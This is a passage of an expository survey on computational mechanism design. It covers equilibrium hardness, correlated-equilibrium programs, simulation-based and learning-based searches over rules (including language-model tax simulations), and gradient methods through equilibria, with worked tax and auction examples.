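The new algorithm doesn't help anyone solve practical instances. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the methods satisfiability solvers already use.

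### A PCP theorem for PPAD

Babichenko and colleagues conjectured the missing equivalent of the PCP theorem. They proposed that generalised circuits stay hard even when a small fixed share of the gates may fail completely and the rest only have to be approximately right. They also asked for an efficient reduction that turns a problem of size n into a circuit only slightly larger than n. Without that efficiency, a lower bound for End of a Line would imply only a much weaker one for generalised circuits.

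The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture in this efficient form, but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

Given such a theorem, Babichenko and colleagues' argument gives a lower bound of n^Ω̃(log n) on the time needed to find approximate two-player equilibria. This bound is slightly tighter than Rubinstein's, and both assume only that End of a Line takes exponential time.

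The theorem matters more when the designer faces many agents. Babichenko and colleagues showed that their circuit problem is equivalent to finding strategies that put all but a small share of the agents within ε of their best response, even if each agent has two actions and interacts with only three others. So a designer who would accept a roughly correct prediction for most agents can still face an exponential computation.

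Some mechanisms have to compute an equilibrium themselves. In a Hylland-Zeckhauser model, people receive artificial money to buy chances of getting goods, and the mechanism has to find prices at which demand matches supply. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* uses the PCP statement to extend a hardness result for such models from a permitted error that shrinks as the problem grows to a fixed one.

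### Correlated equilibrium as a substitute

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting a correlated equilibrium. A linear program can find the best or worst one for any linear objective. For two agents with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 obedience constraints, which is a moderate size for a modern solver. The optimisation can also include the leader's choice. Basilico and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Vincent Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk that an optimistic leader can find the best commitment in polynomial time if the followers play a correlated equilibrium.

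These programs are useful even to a designer who expects a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the values of the worst and best correlated equilibria bound the value of any Nash equilibrium to the designer. In Aumann's two-player example, the best correlated equilibrium has a total payoff of 20/3 (about 6.67). The worst puts probability 1/3 on each of (Up, Left), (Down, Right) and (Up, Right), for a total of 4. The three Nash equilibria have totals of 5, 6 and 6. If one design's worst correlated equilibrium is better than another design's best, the designer can rank the two without finding a Nash equilibrium of either. The ranges often overlap, however, and then this comparison can't rank the designs.

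The linear program has a probability for every combination of actions, so it becomes too large when there are many agents. With 30 agents and two actions each, it has about a billion. Many large games still have a short description, for instance because each agent interacts with only a few others. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to find a correlated equilibrium of many such games in polynomial time, but finding the best one can be NP-hard.

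The designer's problem can be hard even when the agents' problem is trivial. Suppose there is an agent at every point of a network, each chooses In or Out, and all of them are paid 0 whatever they do. Every play is then an equilibrium. Suppose also that the designer wants to maximise the number of agents who choose In, minus the number of lines with both ends In. Switching one end of such a line to Out loses one agent and removes at least one such line, so it never lowers the objective. The best value is therefore the size of the largest independent set (a set of agents with no lines between them), which is NP-hard to find. Changing the equilibrium concept can't help, because the agents' problem is already trivial.

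A correlated equilibrium also needs a source of correlation. If the designer can send private recommendations to the agents, a correlated equilibrium is a natural prediction. Without such recommendations, agents may still reach correlated play by repeatedly adjusting to past results, but they needn't reach the correlated equilibrium the designer prefers.

### Can agents reach an equilibrium that no computer can find?

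If no algorithm can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how a group of people could. Any process that reliably led agents to an equilibrium, such as bargaining, imitation or trial and error, would itself be an algorithm that we could simulate. So, the argument goes, hardness makes the analyst's work more difficult and also gives us a reason to doubt Nash equilibrium as a prediction of behaviour.

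In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study rules by which players adjust their strategies over time. They prove that rules that always lead to a Nash equilibrium exist for all games without special coincidences in their payoffs. But they conjecture that if each step of such a rule could be computed efficiently, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm. They confirm this conjecture for three families of rules.

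The need to communicate can also make an equilibrium hard to find. Suppose each of two players knows only their own payoffs but can do any calculation instantly. In *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Göös and Rubinstein (2018) proved that if each player has N actions, they must exchange about N^(2−o(1)) bits in the worst case to find an ε-approximate equilibrium, for some fixed ε. Each player's payoff table has N² entries, so the players can do little better than share their full tables. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

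The hardness results describe the worst case. Their proofs use games that encode circuits or formulas, which real auctions and road networks aren't designed to do. Traffic equilibria can be found by minimising a convex function, and in the two workers' game it is enough to check a lowest and a highest equilibrium. The designer can also choose rules that make good play easy to find. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder doesn't have to predict the other bids. But such rules can shift the hard problem to the designer. The VCG mechanism makes honest reporting optimal for every agent, but the designer then has to find the outcome with the highest total value, which is NP-hard in many auctions for combinations of goods.

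The argument is strongest when the designer has no such structure to rely on, and it also applies to a single follower. Suppose the trader with the van can't solve knapsack problems and instead loads items in order of net value per unit of weight, skipping any that don't fit. At prices of 5 for A and 3 for B, this trader takes C first and then B, so the leader earns 3 instead of 8. The leader should instead charge just under 3.8 for A and just under 7 for B. The trader then loads A first, after which only B fits, and the leader earns almost 10.8. The best prices for a trader who reasons perfectly are therefore poor prices for this one, and a leader who computed the perfect reply exactly would still mispredict what this trader loads.

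Another reply is that equilibrium describes where behaviour settles, and people may have had years to settle. Drivers in a city or firms in an old market didn't have to work out their habits from scratch. If they have reached an equilibrium, none of them has a reason to leave it, however hard it would have been to compute. But this argument only covers behaviour under the existing rules, not under new ones.

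## How can a designer search over rules by solving or simulating each game?

A designer can compare untried rules by having a computer predict how agents would play under each one. This requires only a procedure that predicts play from the rules, not a formula for the equilibrium.

### The nested loop

Vorobeychik and colleagues automated the search in this way:

1. Propose a design θ.
2. Compute an approximate equilibrium s of the game that θ creates.
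3. Estimate W(θ, s) and check any side conditions.
4. Use the scores so far to propose another design, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The outer search sees only the scores, so it can cope with an objective that has kinks or jumps.

A simple method for step 2 is iterated best response, in which every agent repeatedly switches to its best reply to the others' latest strategies. Suppose the two firms in Stackelberg's market choose simultaneously and both start at 6 units. The best reply to 6 is 3, the best reply to 3 is 4.5, and the best reply to 4.5 is 3.75. Each round halves the distance to the equilibrium output of 4, so ten rounds bring both firms within 0.002 of it.

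In the software inspection game, the same method never converges. If the vendor inspects, the customer complies, so the vendor stops inspecting. The customer then cheats, and the vendor starts inspecting again. A designer who uses this method therefore has to check that it has converged.

The total computing time is the number of designs tried times the time needed to compute one equilibrium. Trying ten values of one parameter takes ten equilibrium computations, but trying every combination of ten values for seven parameters takes ten million, or about 116 days at one second each. Trying fewer designs is faster but may miss the best one.

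### How inner errors mislead the outer search

The government that taxes two firms raises the most revenue with a tax of 5.2. Suppose a simulation starts each evaluation from the outputs the firms choose without a tax, and stops when each firm has moved 80 per cent of the way to its new equilibrium output.

| Tax | Estimated revenue | Equilibrium revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 21.63 | 18.03 |
| 6 | 22.72 | 18.00 |
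| 7.73 | 23.92 | 16.50 |

Among taxes up to 12, estimated revenue is highest at a tax of 7.73. The government would choose that tax expecting to collect 23.92, but would collect only 16.50. The simulation overestimates revenue from high taxes because it stops before the firms have finished cutting their output. Running it for longer would help, but repeating it wouldn't.

Random errors tend to make the winning score too high, even when they do little harm to the choice of design. The taxes of 5.2 and 6 differ by only about 0.03 in revenue, and an error of 0.01 in total output changes the estimate at 6 by 0.06. The search could pick either tax, but they are almost equally good. If 100 equally good designs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average about 2.5 above the true score. The designer should therefore re-estimate the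 winner's score with fresh samples.

### Searching over auctions

For the outer search, Vorobeychik and colleagues used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the current design and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes that make the design worse, but less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape local optima. They solved each game with an iterated best-response solver for two-player games with continuous types and piecewise linear payoffs. Each bidding rule the solver produces is a best response to the previous one, so two nearly identical rules in a row indicate an approximate equilibrium.

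With infinitely many types, a computer can't check every type's participation constraint, so they checked a random sample. If the designer initially considers every failure rate equally likely and all n sampled types pass, the probability that more than a share p of all types would fail is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. They used 50 samples, so for p = 0.06 this probability is 0.94⁵¹, or about 0.04. The designer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of types meet the constraint to within a small tolerance.

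They tested the method on the auction between two people who disagree, and then on sales of one item to two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In these sales, seven parameters set the chance that the higher bidder gets the item and how each bidder's payment depends on the bids. In one version the bidders are spiteful, so each loses utility when the other gains.

| Auction | Objective | Result of the search | Benchmark |
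|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Smallest gap between expected utilities | 1/9 | 1/9 (optimum) |
| Disagreement | Smallest expected absolute gap | 0.176 | 0.22 (truthful design) |
| Disagreement | Winner's expected utility | 0.443–0.444 | 0.444 (optimum) |
| Sale | Revenue | About 0.3 | 0.333 (best truthful design) |
| Sale | Welfare | 0.667 | 0.667 (optimum) |
| Spiteful sale | Revenue | 0.44 | 0.48 (second-price auction) |
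| Spiteful sale | Revenue plus welfare | Revenue of 0.52, with optimal welfare | None known |

The disagreement auction is an easy test because it has only two parameters and fairly simple objectives. In the ordinary sale, the revenue search fell about 10 per cent short of the benchmark. In the spiteful sale, the second-price auction earned more than the design the search found, but some bidder types would rather stay out of that auction.

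The search for revenue alone stopped at 0.44, and a designer could not tell from that result that it had missed a better design. The last row shows that the same family contains a design that earns 0.52 and satisfies the participation constraint after a small adjustment.

Vorobeychik and colleagues had more success rewarding revenue in the objective than imposing a minimum revenue. A designer who cares only about welfare needs one or the other, because payments to bidders leave welfare unchanged, and the search could otherwise choose rules that pay every bidder a billion dollars.

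### When the payoffs come from a simulator

Unlike the payoffs in these auctions, those in a supply chain or an advertising market may not have formulas. *Empirical mechanism design* estimates such payoffs from simulations. The analyst picks a short list of strategies, runs the simulator many times on combinations of them, and averages the results into a table of payoffs. The analyst then uses the equilibrium of that table to predict how agents will behave under one design, and repeats the process for other designs.

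Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, applied this to a competition between trading programs that manage supply chains. The programs were buying far too many supplies at the start of the game, and several rule changes had failed to stop them. The researchers estimated the game at five levels of storage cost. Higher costs reduced the early buying, but no reasonable level would have reduced it enough. The organisers could conclude that they needed to change something other than the storage cost.

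*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, explains how errors in estimated payoffs affect the equilibrium. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, the estimated gain from switching strategy is within 2ε of the true gain, because a gain is the difference between two payoffs. In an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, an agent may therefore still gain up to 2ε in the true game by switching.

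*Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (2012) reports that picking the candidate with the smallest estimated gain was too sensitive to noise. The study instead averaged the designer's objective over every candidate whose estimated gain fell below a threshold, usually 0.005 or 0.01, and smoothed the resulting curve by regression.

In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, Gatchel and Wellman (2025) took a newer approach that avoids building a separate table for each design. They trained neural networks to predict payoffs in a search-advertising auction for any reserve price, the minimum a bid must reach after it is adjusted for the advertiser's quality. Five bidders compete for four advertising slots and choose among ten strategies. They can try to revise their bids after seeing provisional results,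 but a revision may arrive too late.

The researchers trained the networks on reserves of up to 8, then computed equilibria at 300 reserves between 0.05 and 15. Revenue was highest, and roughly flat, at reserves between about 6 and 8. The solver sometimes found different equilibria at neighbouring reserves, which made revenue appear to jump, so the researchers averaged over all the equilibria they found. Local searches with five random restarts came within an average of 2.25 per cent of the best revenue on the full grid, and each solved only 30 to 50 per cent as many games.

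Gatchel and Wellman also tested the candidate equilibria with fresh simulations. They accepted a candidate only if no bidder could gain more than 0.01 by switching to another of the ten strategies. For reserves of up to 8, fewer than 3 per cent of candidates failed. At higher reserves, 40 to 50 per cent failed when the networks predicted payoffs averaged over bidders' types, but only about 2 per cent failed when the networks took a bidder's type as an input.

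However, the researchers then built new strategies that switch among the original ten according to the bidder's type, and these gained more than 0.01 against the accepted equilibria. So the predicted play was close to equilibrium only if bidders were limited to the original ten strategies. The best reserve might change once the new ones are included.

### Planners and agents that learn

Agents in a simulation can also learn strategies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to earn more reward. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used this method for both levels of a tax problem. In their main simulation, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the marginal rate for each income bracket. The agents share the tax revenue equally.

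The planner and the agents learn at the same time. This avoids solving a new game for every tax schedule, but each side has to adapt while the other is changing. To make training more stable, the researchers gradually introduced a penalty for working, then taxes. The early taxes were highly random, so the agents could learn to respond to many schedules before the planner began to optimise.

The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which computes the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy with a single decision per agent, the learned taxes closely matched the formula. In the larger simulation they did better:

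| Agents | Gain over Saez in weighted total utility | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The formula does worse here because it assumes that one person's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. In the four-agent simulation, a higher rate on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy fewer materials, which reduced the incomes of the agents who sold them. A standard regression put the responsiveness of incomes at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the best-performing value in their comparisons, so the gains don't come from tuning the formula badly.

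It is less clear whether the agents were near an equilibrium. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* describes this line of work as having no equilibrium guarantees. The agents did learn to move income between years to pay less tax, so they found some profitable strategies, but they may not have found the best ones. The match with Saez in the simple economy doesn't settle the question either, because each agent's best choice there doesn't depend on what the others do.

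*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022, revised October 2026) separates the two levels again. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with many steps in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. Here the leader can't see what the followers have learned. In each training episode, the leader collects a reward only after the followers have responded to its rule, usually by learning through repeated play.

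The leader must follow the same rule in both stages. Otherwise it could attract the followers with a generous rule and then switch to a harsh one, which would not be a commitment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best policy in this combined problem is the best commitment against the chosen learning procedure, even if that procedure doesn't reach an equilibrium. They also show that if the leader learns only from the reward stage, its average update can lower its payoff, because the update includes the rule's direct effect but leaves out its effect on how the followers play.

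One of their tests is a sale to two buyers. The first buyer values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and the second is equally likely to value it at 0 or 0.4. The seller wants the item to go to whoever values it more. If the seller can only make take-it-or-leave-it offers, one buyer at a time, the best plan is to offer the item to the second buyer at 0.2 and give it to the first if the second refuses. The recipient's average value is then 0.38. The item goes to the buyer who values it less only when the first buyer's value is 1 and the second's is 0.4.

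When each buyer could first send one of two messages, the learned mechanism reached 0.44, the highest value possible, in all 25 runs. In the simulation, buyers adjusted their messages until no type could gain more than 0.05 by always sending a different one. That tolerance is almost as large as the 0.06 improvement. In this example, however, low types sending one message and high types the other is also an exact equilibrium. With six possible values per buyer, no run reached the optimum of 0.694, but the runs' best results averaged 0.684, compared with 0.65 for the best mechanism without messages.

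In another test, two sellers on an online platform use pricing programs that learn from past profits. Such programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The platform decides which sellers to display after seeing their prices, but doesn't know whether their unit cost is 1 or 1.5. It wants to maximise consumer surplus, the value consumers get from the available products beyond what they pay.

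| Display rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
| Fixed price cap | 0.643 |
| Learned rule, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Simple rule favouring the cheaper seller, within limits | 0.736 |
| Learned rule, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |

Testing 10,000 random rules at both costs required 20,000 runs of the sellers' learning, the same number as one training run of the learned rule. The guided search did much better with that number, but it wasn't reliable, since five of its 25 training runs ended below the fixed cap.

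The sellers in this test are learning programs, which may not reach equilibrium. Under the simple rule, the one-period pricing game has exactly one equilibrium for each cost in which sellers don't randomise, but when the cost was low, the programs reached it in only 20 of 25 trials. One of the best learned rules led them to the same prices in all 25. That rule was trained on how these programs learn, so its advantage may not carry over to sellers who learn differently.

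### Language models as taxpayers and planners

Some recent simulations use language models instead of programs trained for one task. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner made simulated households more equal without a large loss of productivity. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) defines the policymaker's best choice for whatever procedure generates the agents' responses, much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues do.

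Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used language models at both levels. Their 100 workers are copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with personas and skills based on US census data. Each worker chooses weekly hours, and a planner can change each tax bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points once per tax year. The workers and planner adjust their choices using a history of earlier choices and results, and no model is retrained.

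The length of the tax year determines how long the workers have to adapt before the planner acts again:

| Steps per tax year | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The simulations with short tax years also had fewer steps in total. But the planner could set taxes about 23 to 47 times in each simulation, and the one with the fewest tax years tied for the best result. So the low scores probably come from stopping the workers' adjustment too early, as in the example with the two firms.

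With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93 per cent more welfare than the US federal schedule. Trying variations on the planner's schedule raised the gain to 114 per cent, so the planner had not found the best one. The size of the gain depends partly on a language model's judgements, because welfare in this experiment includes a penalty for workers the model judges to be dissatisfied with their taxes.

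Karten and colleagues' evidence that the workers had reached an equilibrium is that average utility stopped changing within about 120 steps of a new schedule. This shows that the workers had stopped improving, but they might have had better options they hadn't tried. A stronger test is to hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and search for a better strategy for one worker at a time. The result would still depend on how wide the search is, as Gatchel and Wellman found when their new strategies beat equilibria that had passed a narrower test.

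## How can a designer follow gradients through an equilibrium?

Simulating a game gives the designer a single score for the design. The gradient of the designer's objective, W, is more informative because it shows whether a small increase in each design parameter would help. With θ for the parameters and s for the agents' equilibrium play, the gradient is the sum of the direct effect, ∂W/∂θ, and the effect through play, (∂W/∂s)(ds/dθ). The difficult part is ds/dθ, which a computer can find from the equilibrium conditions or by simulating how the agents learn.

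### Differentiating the equilibrium conditions

Suppose the equations F(θ, s) = 0 define the equilibrium. They might require, for instance, that every agent's marginal payoff be zero. When θ changes slightly, s has to change in a way that keeps F at zero:

∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂s)(ds/dθ) = 0.

If the matrix ∂F/∂s is invertible, this gives

ds/dθ = −(∂F/∂s)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

The calculation, called implicit differentiation, needs the equilibrium at the current θ but no formula for the equilibrium at other values.

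Take the two taxed firms again, but suppose that neither has production costs. With a tax of θ per unit, their first-order conditions are

12 − θ − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0 and 12 − θ − q₁ − 2q₂ = 0.

Let a and b be the changes in q₁ and q₂ per unit of tax. Differentiating the two conditions gives 2a + b = −1 and a + 2b = −1, so a and b are both −1/3. If its rival's output stayed fixed, a firm would cut its own by 1/2 per unit of tax. Each firm cuts less here because its rival's cut raises the price.

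At a tax of θ = 3, each firm makes 3 units and the government collects 18. If outputs stayed fixed, revenue would rise by 6 per unit of tax. But total output falls by 2/3 per unit of tax, which costs the government 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the true gradient is 6 − 2 = 4. In general, the gradient is 8 − 4θ/3, which reaches zero at θ = 6, where revenue peaks at 24. A government that repeatedly moves the tax by half the gradient goes from 3 to 5, then 5.67, then 5.89. If it ignored the firms' response, it would keep raising the tax until the tax reached 12 and the firms produced nothing.

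With many rule parameters, the designer doesn't have to compute a separate response for each one. It is enough to solve one linear system,

(∂F/∂s)ᵀv = (∂W/∂s)ᵀ,

and the gradient is then ∂W/∂θ − vᵀ∂F/∂θ. In the tax example v = (−1, −1), which gives 6 − 2 = 4 again. Each step therefore takes one equilibrium and one linear system, however many parameters the rules have. The matrix can still be a problem, because it has a row and a column for every variable in the agents' play. With 10,000 variables it has 100 million entries, and Li and colleagues warn that in large problems even storing it may be impractical.

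Another difficulty is that limits on the agents' choices can leave the equilibrium without a derivative at some points. When firm 2 had costs of 3.2 per unit, it shut down at a tax of 5.6. Total output falls by 2/3 per unit of tax below that point and by 1/2 above it, so it has no derivative at 5.6. Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2024), in *On decentralized computation of the leader's strategy in bi-level games*, differentiate the followers' KKT conditions and check at every step that the requirements for implicit differentiation hold. Each follower computes its own part of the derivative and sends it to the leader, so followers can keep their objectives and constraints private.

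### Differentiating the agents' learning

A designer can instead simulate the agents as they adjust towards equilibrium and differentiate through the simulation, a method known as unrolling. Automatic differentiation software records every arithmetic step and applies the chain rule backwards through the record. Unrolling avoids inverting a matrix, but the record grows with every round of learning, so a designer may want to differentiate only the last few rounds.

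The tax example shows the error this shortcut can cause. Suppose the firms are in equilibrium at the current tax, and the government estimates how their outputs would respond to a tax change by following a few rounds of best replies. In the first round, each firm cuts its output by 1/2 per unit of tax. In the second, each firm also reacts to its rival's cut, so the total cut shrinks to 1/4. The estimates alternate above and below the true value of 1/3.

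| Rounds differentiated | Change in each output per unit of tax | Gradient at θ = 3 | Tax where the search stops | Revenue there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 3 | 4.8 | 23.04 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 6.86 | 23.51 |
| 3 | −0.375 | 3.75 | 5.65 | 23.92 |
| 4 | −0.3125 | 4.125 | 6.19 | 23.98 |
| All | −0.333 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

With one round, the government stops at a tax of 4.8 even though it observes the exact equilibrium at every tax it tries. More iterations of the search won't help, because the estimated gradient is zero at 4.8.

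Li and colleagues found a way to bound the error. In their T-step Cournot game, the leader takes the followers' current play as given but anticipates their next T rounds of adjustment. The taxes in the table solve this game for different values of T. Each is paired with its true equilibrium, so its revenue can't exceed the optimum. In their T-step monopoly model, the leader also chooses the play from which the T rounds start, so the leader's revenue is at least the optimum. For the tax, this upper bound is 36 with one round, 27 with three and 24.75 with five. Five rounds are therefore enough to show that the best revenue lies between 23.99 and 24.75.

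With no rounds, the two models reduce to simultaneous play and monopoly, which give Stackelberg's leader profits of 16 and 36, one below and one above the true 18. Li and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially as T grows if the game between the followers is strongly monotone and certain other conditions hold.

### Moving the rules and the play together

Solving the game exactly at every step wastes computation while the design is still far from the best one. Liu and colleagues instead have the agents and the designer each take one small step per iteration. The agents move towards higher payoffs under the current rules, and the designer applies the implicit formula to their current play as if it were an equilibrium. The gradient is wrong at first, but if the rules and the play both stop changing, the play must be an equilibrium, so the gradient is correct.

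Whether they stop changing depends on the step sizes. Suppose the government changes the tax by the full gradient each time. If the firms reach equilibrium before every change, the tax overshoots 6, but its distance from 6 shrinks to a third at each step. If the firms make only one best reply between changes, the tax swings more and more widely around 6. If the government instead changes the tax by half the gradient, the tax converges to 6 in both cases.

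Liu and colleagues therefore slow the designer down relative to the agents. At iteration k, the designer's step is proportional to 1/k and the agents' steps are proportional to 1/k^(2/3). They prove that the expected squared distance from the best incentives shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/3), even if the agents observe their payoffs with noise. Under this bound, making the expected squared distance ten times smaller can take about 32 times as many iterations.

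The bound is weaker when the agents choose probabilities, as when drivers divide themselves among routes. The error shrinks like k^(−2/7), so the same improvement can take about 3,200 times as many iterations. The agents' learning rule multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff, so an action whose probability has fallen almost to zero recovers very slowly. To prevent this, the algorithm mixes a small, shrinking amount of uniform play into the strategies. On a model of the Sioux Falls road network with 20 tolled links, the version without mixing failed after a few iterations.

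Their other test sets a separate emission tax for each of 100 firms. The two benchmark methods solve for equilibrium at every step.

| Method | Iterations | Milliseconds per iteration | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | 519 | 137.89 | 71.56 |
| Implicit differentiation | 626 | 18.04 | 11.29 |
| Single loop | 813 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

The single loop needed more iterations but was more than five times as fast overall. It still has to solve a linear system at each step, so the size of the matrix remains a limit.

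### Doing without the matrix

Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, proposed a method for several followers that uses only first derivatives. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute an approximate equilibrium z of the followers' game.
2. Find the play y that minimises the leader's cost plus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the followers' total loss when each moves from z to y while the others stay at z.
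3. Move the leader's decision along the gradient of this sum, holding y and z fixed.
4. Increase λ.

As λ grows, y approaches z. The small gap between them, multiplied by λ, measures how easily the followers' choices shift, so it replaces the missing derivative. Jeongyeol Kwon and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 for a single follower.

With several followers, the update as printed can give the wrong gradient. In the tax example at θ = 3, the computed gradient approaches 3 as λ grows, but the true gradient is 4. Step 3 holds z fixed, so it leaves out each firm's reaction to its rival's change in output. This is the same error as differentiating one round of best replies, and it leads to the same tax of 4.8. The example meets the paper's assumptions if we add a multiple of θ² to each firm's cost, which changes nobody's behaviour.

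The printed method therefore doesn't always reach a stationary point, a design where the true gradient is zero. According to the paper's theorem, it should reach a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is at most ε, after a number of gradient evaluations that grows slightly faster than k²/ε⁶ for k followers. When a single function has the same first-order conditions as the followers' game, penalising increases in that function corrects the method. In the tax example, this gives the correct gradient of 4.

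The omission causes no problem when the followers don't affect one another. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents with separate decision problems. It requires the agents' total value to match the best they could achieve, and estimates the gradients from sampled behaviour.

A designer who doesn't know the agents' costs can't use any of these formulas, but may not need them. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner who can charge or subsidise each agent at a separate rate per unit of action. The planner raises an agent's rate in proportion to the harm that slightly more of that agent's action would do to society. If the agents' game is strongly monotone, this moves the equilibrium in a direction that lowers the social cost, whatever the private costs are.

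Suppose a regulator wants the two firms to make 3 units and 2 units, and measures social cost by the squared distance from these targets. The rule then raises a firm's charge while its output is above target and lowers it while output is below. The charges settle at 4 and 5. The regulator does not need to know the demand curve or the firms' costs.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that their rule converges to the social optimum even if the planner sees only the agents' unfinished adjustments, provided that the planner's steps eventually become negligible compared with the agents'. The planner also has to know a suitable region of charges around the right ones. The rule doesn't cover the revenue problem, in which both firms pay the same tax and the objective depends directly on the tax rate.

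### Selecting an equilibrium that has a derivative

If a game has several equilibria, ds/dθ has no meaning until someone chooses among them, and the chosen equilibrium may jump as θ changes. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Vinzenz Thoma, Georgios Piliouras and Luke Marris use approximate correlated equilibria, in which a player may gain up to ε by disobeying. These form a convex set. The researchers select the distribution σ in the set with the highest entropy,

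H(σ) = −Σ σ(a) log σ(a),

where the sum runs over all joint actions a. This is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints, and there is only one.

An example with one agent and two actions shows why ε has to be positive. Suppose action B pays δ more than action A. The agent may play A with probability p only if pδ ≤ ε, and entropy is highest when p is as close to 1/2 as this allows. If ε = 0, then p is 1/2 when the actions pay the same and drops to 0 as soon as B pays any more. If ε = 0.01, as in the researchers' experiments, p stays at 1/2 until δ = 0.02 and then falls gradually as 0.01/δ, with a kink at 0.02 but no jump. In general, the selected equilibrium changes at a bounded rate near any given design, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a derivative almost everywhere.

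Computing this derivative exactly is slow in large games, so the researchers use two neural networks. The first, trained in advance, predicts the maximum-entropy equilibrium of any two-player game with 2 to 16 actions per player. The second takes a description of a design problem as input and outputs the rules. During training, the gradient of the designer's loss passes back through the equilibrium network, whose weights stay fixed, to the network that outputs the rules. The trained system can then produce rules for a new problem in one pass, without a new search.

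They tested it on three tasks:

- Contracts: a principal who can't see two agents' actions promises them payments that depend on the outcome.
- Inverse equilibrium: the designer chooses payoffs so that the resulting equilibrium matches a given distribution of play.
- Scheduling: two players choose machines for their jobs, and the designer sets taxes to reduce the time until the last machine finishes.

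The researchers ran each task with correlated equilibria and with coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey before they see their recommendation. They scored the rules with the equilibrium network and then with an exact solver. They also used a local search to see how much a small adjustment could improve the rules.

| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Score from the network | Score from the exact solver | Exact score after local search |
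|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain for the principal | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Inverse equilibrium: distance from target | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
| | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |

Average results beat doing nothing in every row. For comparison, uniform play is 0.400 from the target. But the exact solver gave worse scores throughout. Under correlated equilibrium, 48 per cent of the proposed contracts left the principal worse off than offering no contract. The researchers suspect that the rule-proposing network exploits errors in the equilibrium network, and they suggest continuing to train the equilibrium network on the games that the proposed rules create.

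The prediction also depends on agents playing the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The researchers point out that this choice never gives the principal's most optimistic value. It isn't a worst-case guarantee either, since other equilibria in the set may be worse.

### Smoothing the reply of a risk-averse follower

A different kind of smoothing works when the follower already has a single best reply. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies a leader who commits to probabilities before a random state of the world determines the payoffs. Suppose one of the follower's actions pays 1 only if it rains, the other pays 1 only if it stays dry, and both kinds of weather are equally likely. Sinha's main example of a risk-averse utility is

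−(1/r) log E[exp(−rX)],

where X is the payoff and r measures risk aversion. With r = 1, either action alone is worth about 0.38. An even mix is worth 0.5, because the model averages over the follower's own randomising and so counts the mix as a certain payoff of 1/2 in either weather.

Sinha gives two conditions under which the follower has exactly one best reply, and that reply changes continuously with the leader's commitment. An optimistic and a pessimistic leader then make the same prediction. The reply can still have kinks where an action's probability reaches zero, so the method adds τ times the entropy of the follower's strategy to the follower's objective. Every action then has a positive probability, and implicit differentiation works. With n actions, this change lowers the follower's payoff by at most τ log n, which is about 0.000006 for 400 actions and τ = 10⁻⁶ on a payoff scale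 from 0 to 1.

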